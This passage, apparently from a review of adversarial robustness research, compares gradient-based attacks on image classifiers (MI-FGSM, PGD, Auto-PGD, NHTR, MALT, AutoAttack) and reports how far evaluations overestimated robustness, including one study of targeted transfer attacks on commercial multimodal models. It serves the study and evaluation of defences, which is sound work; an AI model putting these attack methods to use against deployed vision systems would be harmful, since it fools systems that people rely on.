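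Adding RAP to MI-FGSM raised the average transfer success rate by 16.3 points across 12 pairings of networks, in tests on 1,000 images with a radius of 16/255. The rate from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 rose from 50.3% to 75.9%. The loss around the perturbed images also looked flatter when plotted. But the benefit depended on the source network and the attack. With VGG-16 as the source, adding RAP to I-FGSM changed its success rates by only −0.7, 1.5 and 2.7 points, while adding it to MI-FGSM raised them by about 13 points each.

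Flatness and overfitting are closely related explanations, since a sharp peak is one kind of peculiarity a source model can have. But they lead to different attacks. Averaging over several source models can remove any kind of peculiarity, while RAP searches for flat regions using only one.

### Did the early attacks stop too soon?

Researchers often tested transfer with 10 or 20 steps, which may have been too few to show what iterative attacks can do. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) raise this objection to tests of targeted attacks in *On Success and Simplicity*. They combined momentum with smoothing the gradient, which imitates small shifts of the image, and with randomly resizing and padding the image at every step.

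With ResNet-50 as the source and a radius of 16, this attack made an unseen DenseNet-121 give the chosen label for 26.9% of 1,000 images after 20 steps, 39.4% after 100 and 42.6% after 300. Extra steps helped more with a different loss. As the source becomes confident in the chosen class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score shrinks towards zero. Zhao, Liu and Larson maximised the score itself, so this gradient stayed constant. With their loss, the success rate rose from 29.3% after 20 steps to 72.5% after 300.

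Stopping early can change which loss performs better. In their test with several source models, a loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

The objection applies less to the results that favoured FGSM, because those came from untargeted attacks, which Zhao, Liu and Larson found to converge quickly. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success against unseen networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. For targeted attacks, Zhao, Liu and Larson report that momentum alone made little difference, whereas random resizing and padding helped substantially.

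Momentum's advantage in untargeted attacks looks smaller in the longest runs. Qin, Fan and colleagues used 400 steps of 2/255, enough for any pixel value to reverse direction and still reach its limit. Averaged over their 12 pairings, I-FGSM succeeded on 57.6% of images and MI-FGSM on 65.9%. Momentum's lead was 28 points in Dong and colleagues' ten-step tests, but the networks and images were different, so the number of steps may not be the cause. The 400-step comparison also didn't include FGSM, so we can't tell from it whether FGSM would still beat I-FGSM run for that many steps.

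*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate attacks on unseen models, recommends running an attack until its success rate stops rising. When the review ran targeted attacks for 100 steps instead of the usual 40, most of them improved. But more steps do not help indefinitely. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted transfer to six commercial models that process both images and text. The mean success rate rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, but was 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the small changes after 300 steps could be due to chance.

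### Later forms of momentum

Several later attacks keep MI-FGSM's running sum but change where or how they compute the gradients. The Nesterov version, NI-FGSM, computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current image, at x + δₜ + αgₜ, so it can respond to a bend before reaching it. In the two-variable example, this turns u back at the third step, and the attack reaches 0.42, as I-FGSM did. The variance-reduced version, VMI-FGSM, also uses gradients from random nearby points, so the direction depends less on the exact position of the current image.

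In 2025, Tao and colleagues introduced AdaMI, an attack that replaces the sign function with a division. It divides each entry of the momentum sum by the square root of a running average of that entry's square. If the average includes only the latest value, the result is the sign, and the attack is the same as MI-FGSM. If the average also includes earlier values, the attack changes a pixel less once its momentum has become small. They prove that, with suitable settings, the average of AdaMI's iterates approaches the maximum of any concave loss, whereas fixed-size sign steps may never settle.

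The same year, Long, Tian and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, penalised curvature directly. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the second derivatives along all the inputs. Near a maximum it is negative, so an attack that simply minimised the trace would seek out sharper peaks. Their method, NHTR, penalises the negative of the trace instead. They estimate the trace from the loss at three points on a line along the gradient, and the resulting attack maximises

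0.3·L(x′) + 0.35·L(x′ + hz) + 0.35·L(x′ − hz)

where x′ is a random point near the current image, z is the gradient's direction and h is a short distance. A sharp peak scores badly because the loss is low on both sides of it.

The table compares these attacks in two sets of tests, and most attacks in each set ran for ten steps. Tao and colleagues counted only images that the networks had classified correctly, while Long and colleagues report the share of 1,000 test images that the target misclassified.

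| Attack | ResNet-34 to Inception v3, radius 8/255 (Tao and colleagues) | Inception v3 to five other networks, average, radius 16/255 (Long and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6% | – |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | – |
| NI-FGSM | 38.1% | 44.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| RAP | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| PGN, which penalises steep gradients | 59.5% | 64.1% |
| NHTR | – | 69.7% |

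AdaMI improves only slightly on MI-FGSM, by 1.6 points here and by about two on average over the seven unseen networks in the main comparison. Tao and colleagues also tested Auto-PGD, a white-box attack that adjusts its own step size and includes a mild form of momentum. It fooled the unseen Inception v3 on 20.8% of images, almost the same rate as I-FGSM, so neither its more careful search of the source network's loss nor its form of momentum did much for transfer.

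Nesterov momentum gained 1.3 points over MI-FGSM in one study and 13.4 in the other. Different networks and radii may explain the gap, but the scale of the running sum could also matter. Dividing a gradient by its ℓ1 norm makes its entries tiny in a large image, so the look-ahead αgₜ is close to zero and NI-FGSM is almost identical to MI-FGSM. Dividing by the mean absolute entry instead would make the look-ahead about as long as an ordinary step. This choice doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the running sum.

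Long and colleagues' results fit the idea that flat maxima transfer better. The average Hessian trace at the perturbed images was −12.5 for RAP, −9.3 for PGN and −5.2 for NHTR, and the success rates rise in the same order. But three attacks are too few to separate the effect of flatness from that of their other differences. At every step, NHTR averages over 20 random points from a neighbourhood three times as wide as the attack's own radius, and this averaging may improve transfer by itself. NHTR also computes three gradients for each point, or 600 per image over ten steps, while MI-FGSM computes ten.

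## How close iterative attacks come to the worst case

In white-box tests, iterative attacks usually beat single steps by a wide margin, but the feasible set may contain points with higher loss than either reaches. Mądry and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that first-order attacks, which use only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. They call PGD a universal first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand every other first-order attack.

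The conjecture compares PGD only with other gradient attacks, so it can hold even if the isolated higher maxima mentioned earlier exist, as long as gradient attacks would struggle to find them. Mądry and colleagues liken this to modern cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power.

### Testing the conjecture

Their main evidence is the clustering of PGD's final losses over 100,000 random starts, described earlier. They also attacked their adversarially trained networks by maximising the margin instead of cross-entropy. After 40 steps on handwritten digits (MNIST), the network kept 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.2% under the cross-entropy attack. But they used PGD to optimise both losses, so the test is weak evidence about other search methods.

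PGD's results also depend heavily on its settings. In the MNIST tests described earlier, the network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Assuming the images it already misclassified stay wrong, FGSM fooled it on 3.2% of all images, a single 40-step PGD run on 5.6% and the longest PGD attack on 9.5%. The 40-step run therefore missed at least two fifths of the vulnerable images, and FGSM missed about two thirds.

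Croce and Hein later got a slightly better result with the Square attack, which has less information because it sees only the network's scores. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they report that it lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier to 88.56%, compared with a previously reported 89.62%. Mądry and colleagues had expected attackers without gradients to do worse.

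### Exact minimal perturbations

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measures how far the best attack falls short of the optimum, which comparing attacks with each other cannot show. It does this on a network small enough to analyse exactly, using Reluplex, a program that treats a network as a set of linear equations and ReLU constraints. Given a distance, Reluplex either finds an input within that distance of the original that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class, or proves that none exists. A binary search over distances then finds the size of the smallest successful perturbation to within 0.001.

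The problem is NP-complete, so the researchers used a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, which still classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They took ten images and tried all nine wrong labels for each. They compared the exact answers with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative minimum-norm attack. The table shows the average ℓ∞ perturbation sizes for the cases that Reluplex solved.

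| Network | Cases solved, out of 90 | Iterative attack | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained with PGD | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

For both networks, the exact search found perturbations that were on average 11.6% smaller than those from the iterative attack. In many cases, however, the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the best iterative one. A gap that large can change the result of a robustness test. If the attack needs a radius of 0.050 but the true minimum is 0.035, a test that runs the attack at 0.040 would wrongly count the image as robust.

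In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first pointed away from the smallest perturbation, and the attack ended at a worse local optimum. If the attack first took a small step towards the smallest perturbation, gradient descent found it, but random first steps helped little. When the attack did poorly on an image, it tended to do so for many target classes. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the smallest perturbations were 21% to 47% better than the attack's, so switching to another target would not have closed the gap.

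Carlini and colleagues read their results as support for the universality conjecture, because the average gap was small. The results can't test the conjecture directly, since Reluplex is not a gradient attack and the iterative attack was not PGD. The average for the normally trained network may also understate the gap, because Reluplex ran out of time on 52 of the 90 cases, and the iterative attack's perturbations in those cases were nearly twice as large on average as in the solved ones.

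### Checking whether an attack has converged

Exact search is impractical on large networks, but an attacker can check whether PGD could still make progress. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose the measure

c(xₜ) = ε‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁ − (xₜ − x₀)·∇L(xₜ)

where x₀ is the original image and xₜ the current one. It is the largest further gain that the gradient at xₜ predicts anywhere in the feasible set. The first term is the predicted change from x₀ to the best corner, and the second subtracts the part that the attack has already covered. At the original image, c is simply the gain that FGSM predicts.

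Each pixel value contributes ε|gᵢ| − δᵢgᵢ, which is never negative. It is zero only if the gradient entry gᵢ is zero or the pixel value has already moved the full ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign.

If the loss is concave, the linear approximation never underestimates it, so the optimisation gap cannot exceed c. On the two-variable loss u − 2u² + 0.5v with a radius of 0.6, I-FGSM ends at (0.2, 0.6), where c is 0.08 and the gap is 0.005, while FGSM ends at (0.6, 0.6), where c is 1.68 and the gap is 0.245.

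If the loss is not concave, a small c proves much less. On the cubic loss u³ − 6u² + 9u with a radius of 5, c is zero at u = 1, where the loss is only 4 and the maximum is 20. It is also zero at u = 3, which is a local minimum. If the gradient is zero at the original image, c is zero before the attack takes its first step. A positive c does show that the attack has not reached a local maximum, provided the loss is smooth, because a slight move towards the corner given by the signs of the gradient would raise the loss.

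Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 10-step PGD, attacked it with the same method, and sorted the results into 20 groups by their value of c. Groups with a lower c had a higher average loss and lower accuracy, in a nearly linear relationship. They also tracked c and the loss for 20 randomly chosen images during the attack. For each image, c fell steadily towards zero, but the losses levelled off at widely different values.

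*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) treats a c that stays above zero as a sign of a rugged loss. With one input, for example, if the gradient never changed sign, PGD with enough steps would reach the edge of the range and c would be zero.

### Adapting the step size

A fixed step can keep PGD from converging, either by making it jump back and forth over a peak or by leaving it too little reach. Croce and Hein also object that PGD takes the same steps however many it has left, and doesn't react when the loss stops rising. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, works as follows under an ℓ∞ limit:

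1. Take a sign step of size η from the current image x and clip the result to the feasible set, which gives a point z. Initially, η is 2ε.
2. Move to x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x′), where x′ is the previous image, and clip again. The last term adds momentum. The first iteration has no previous image, so it moves straight to z.
3. Save the new image if its loss is the highest so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since. After halving, continue from the best image found so far.

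With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early intervals are longer so that the attack can explore with large steps before refining its best result. The user chooses only the number of steps.

A step of 2ε can move any pixel value from one end of its range to the other, so the first step normally lands on a corner. If the attack starts from the original image, this is the same corner that FGSM reaches. Auto-PGD keeps the best image it finds, so in that case its final loss can't be lower than FGSM's. On the cubic loss, it would reach the maximum of 20 in one step, whereas I-FGSM stopped at 4.

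Halving the step helps when the attack keeps stepping over the maximum. On the two-variable loss, I-FGSM eventually alternated between (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6). If we ignore momentum, restarting from (0.2, 0.6) with a step of 0.1 gains nothing, but a step of 0.05 reaches the maximum at (0.25, 0.6).

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy and the same number of steps, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Its average advantage over the most reliable version of PGD was small, lowering accuracy to 54.00% compared with 54.84%. Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search.

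### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The choice of loss made a larger difference. Let zᵢ be the network's score for class i and pᵢ its probability. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where y is the correct class and the sum covers the wrong ones. Every term nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain of the correct class. Sign steps ignore the gradient's size, but they can't recover a direction from zeros.

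Rounding makes this worse. Suppose the correct class leads one wrong class by 20 points and the others are much further behind. Then p_y is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1 and the first term becomes zero. With a lead of 110 points, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, and so the whole gradient is zero.

An iterative attack can fall far short of the worst case. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the scores by a positive constant made ordinary PGD much more effective, even though this cannot change a predicted label.

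The margin loss avoids the problem because it contains no exponentials. It still grows or shrinks with the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the loss. The table shows average accuracy over the 43 networks under each combination of attack and loss.

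| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while switching Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5. A few networks account for much of the 5.5-point drop. One network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR, which would contribute about two of those points.

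Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the scores before every step. They multiply them by t/Δ, where Δ is the lead of the highest score over the second-highest, so that the lead becomes t. Before the attack succeeds, the part of the gradient that compares the top two classes has a weight of

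(t/Δ)(1 − p)

where p is the top class's probability after rescaling. Rounding errors have a roughly fixed maximum size, so making this weight as large as possible minimises their relative effect.

With two classes, the best t is about 1.28. If the original lead is 20, rescaling multiplies the weight by nearly seven million. An earlier version of the method always used t = 1, which gives about 97% of the maximum weight with two classes. That may be why recomputing the best t at every step gained so little, usually less than 0.1 points.

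Yu and colleagues' table includes 15 CIFAR-10 networks attacked within a radius of 8/255. On 14 of them, 100 steps of PGD with their loss brought accuracy within 0.4 points of the best known attack results, which took at least 4,900 steps. With cross-entropy, 100 steps left accuracy 1.2 to 3.5 points too high on 13 of the networks and about 39 points too high on the one with vanishing gradients.

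Yu and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the network with vanishing gradients but less so for the others, because rescaling the scores also changes how much weight each wrong class receives. The attack would therefore take different steps even with exact arithmetic. Repeating the cross-entropy attack with 64-bit numbers would help separate the two effects.

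### Choosing a target class

The remaining network in that comparison, trained with the MMA method, kept 47.05% accuracy under the rescaled loss, while the best known attack reduced it to 39.76%. Similarly, when Croce and Hein attacked another MMA network using Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, the untargeted version left 50.26% accuracy, and the version that targeted particular wrong classes left 41.74%.

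An untargeted margin or DLR attack pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, even if another class would be easier to reach. Targeting each class in turn avoids this. Croce and Hein found that nine targeted runs beat five untargeted ones in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though some of this advantage may come from the four extra runs. On MNIST, the targeted attack did worse on six of nine networks.

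The effect was much larger when Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3. At a radius of 16, I-FGSM reduced accuracy to 25.9%, while the iterative attack towards the least likely class, which differed only in its loss, reduced it to 0.7%.

The 25.9% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the later results of Dong and colleagues, whose untargeted I-FGSM fooled an Inception v3 on every image at the same radius. They counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and counting the same way for Kurakin and colleagues widens the gap. The network that Kurakin and colleagues attacked classified 78.3% of clean images correctly, and about a third of those were still classified correctly after the attack.

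Vanishing gradients could explain why the network still classified some images correctly. The gradient for the correct label can disappear when the network is confident, while the gradient for the least likely class stays large until the attack nears its target. This would fit how accuracy levelled off, falling only from 28.1% at a radius of 4 to 25.9% at a radius of 16. But Dong and colleagues used the same loss, and their attack left no images correctly classified. They used different images and took ten steps of 1.6 levels instead of 20 steps of one level, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the discrepancy.

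Trying every target is practical with ten classes but slow with ImageNet's 1,000, so researchers usually try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, show that these can be the wrong nine. For a linear classifier under an ℓ2 limit, the perturbation needed to reach class i has length

(z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zᵢ‖

The numerator is how far class i trails, and the denominator is how quickly the attacker can close the gap. If a class trails by 2 points and the gap shrinks by 1 point per unit of distance, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 2. A class that trails by 6 points but closes 6 per unit needs a perturbation of only length 1, despite its lower score.

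Their method, MALT, computes this ratio at the original image for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes. It then runs targeted Auto-PGD towards the nine with the smallest ratios. On two ImageNet images on which the standard combination of attacks had failed, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score. MALT chooses its targets by assuming the loss is nearly linear, but still takes up to 100 steps towards each one.

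### How far reported robustness fell

Croce and Hein built that standard combination, AutoAttack, in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, towards nine target classes
- FAB, a minimum-norm gradient attack, also towards nine target classes
- the Square attack, with 5,000 queries

AutoAttack's developers tested it on networks from 35 papers, most of which had relied on PGD or weaker attacks. Among 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and an MNIST network fell from 64.25% to zero.

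The largest drops came mostly from defences that made gradients or losses misleading. For networks with ordinary adversarial training, PGD had come much closer to AutoAttack's result. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% under PGD to 44.04% under AutoAttack. Qin and colleagues' locally linear network was the only one whose accuracy did not fall. They had already tested it using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps and reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack left 52.84%.

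Each component of AutoAttack fell well behind the best component on some network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Targeted Auto-PGD with DLR was the most reliable, at less than 12 points behind.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It left 18.50% accuracy on a network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, but when Croce and Hein gave Square more queries and restarts, that attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. On one MNIST network, AutoAttack came very close to the worst case. It left 93.96% accuracy, compared with the 96.38% reported in the original paper, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images.

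Results with MALT suggest that much of AutoAttack's computation is unnecessary on well-behaved networks. Melamed and colleagues report that on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and a few more, using about 1,900 forward and backward passes per image instead of 9,727. But MALT depends entirely on gradients, so replacing AutoAttack with it would be risky on a network that masks them.

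### Attack comparisons in 2025 and 2026

AttackBench (Cinà et al., 2025) compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The optimality score has a maximum of 100, but it is measured only relative to the other attacks, so even a score of 100 would not prove that no smaller perturbations exist.

| Attack, ℓ∞ limit | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
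| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| I-FGSM | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| FGSM | 62.9 | – |

The benchmark searches for the smallest radius at which each fixed-budget attack succeeds, so FGSM's score reflects its best step length for each image. It still scored about 32 points behind I-FGSM. The 2016 algorithm, given nearly 1,000 gradients per image, came within a few points of the best attacks. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and only some used momentum.

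Implementation details sometimes mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On ImageNet, one version of Auto-PGD scored 97.0 and another 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that the better one used the DLR loss by default, while the other used cross-entropy. The two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, so the effect depends on the network. A third version scored only 77.5 on CIFAR-10. It also did badly in the ℓ1 tests, where the researchers traced the problem to its default of five restarts, which used up the available computation before the attack reached smaller radii.

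Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) say in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that AutoAttack is still the usual test for CIFAR networks without random components, with results on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Their own network starts from random internal states, so its gradient changes from one run to the next. They used a variant of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each point, and report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. To check for masked gradients, they also ran the Square attack, transfer attacks and PGD with 10 to 100 steps. They caution against comparing their result directly with those on the leaderboard because the attacks were different.
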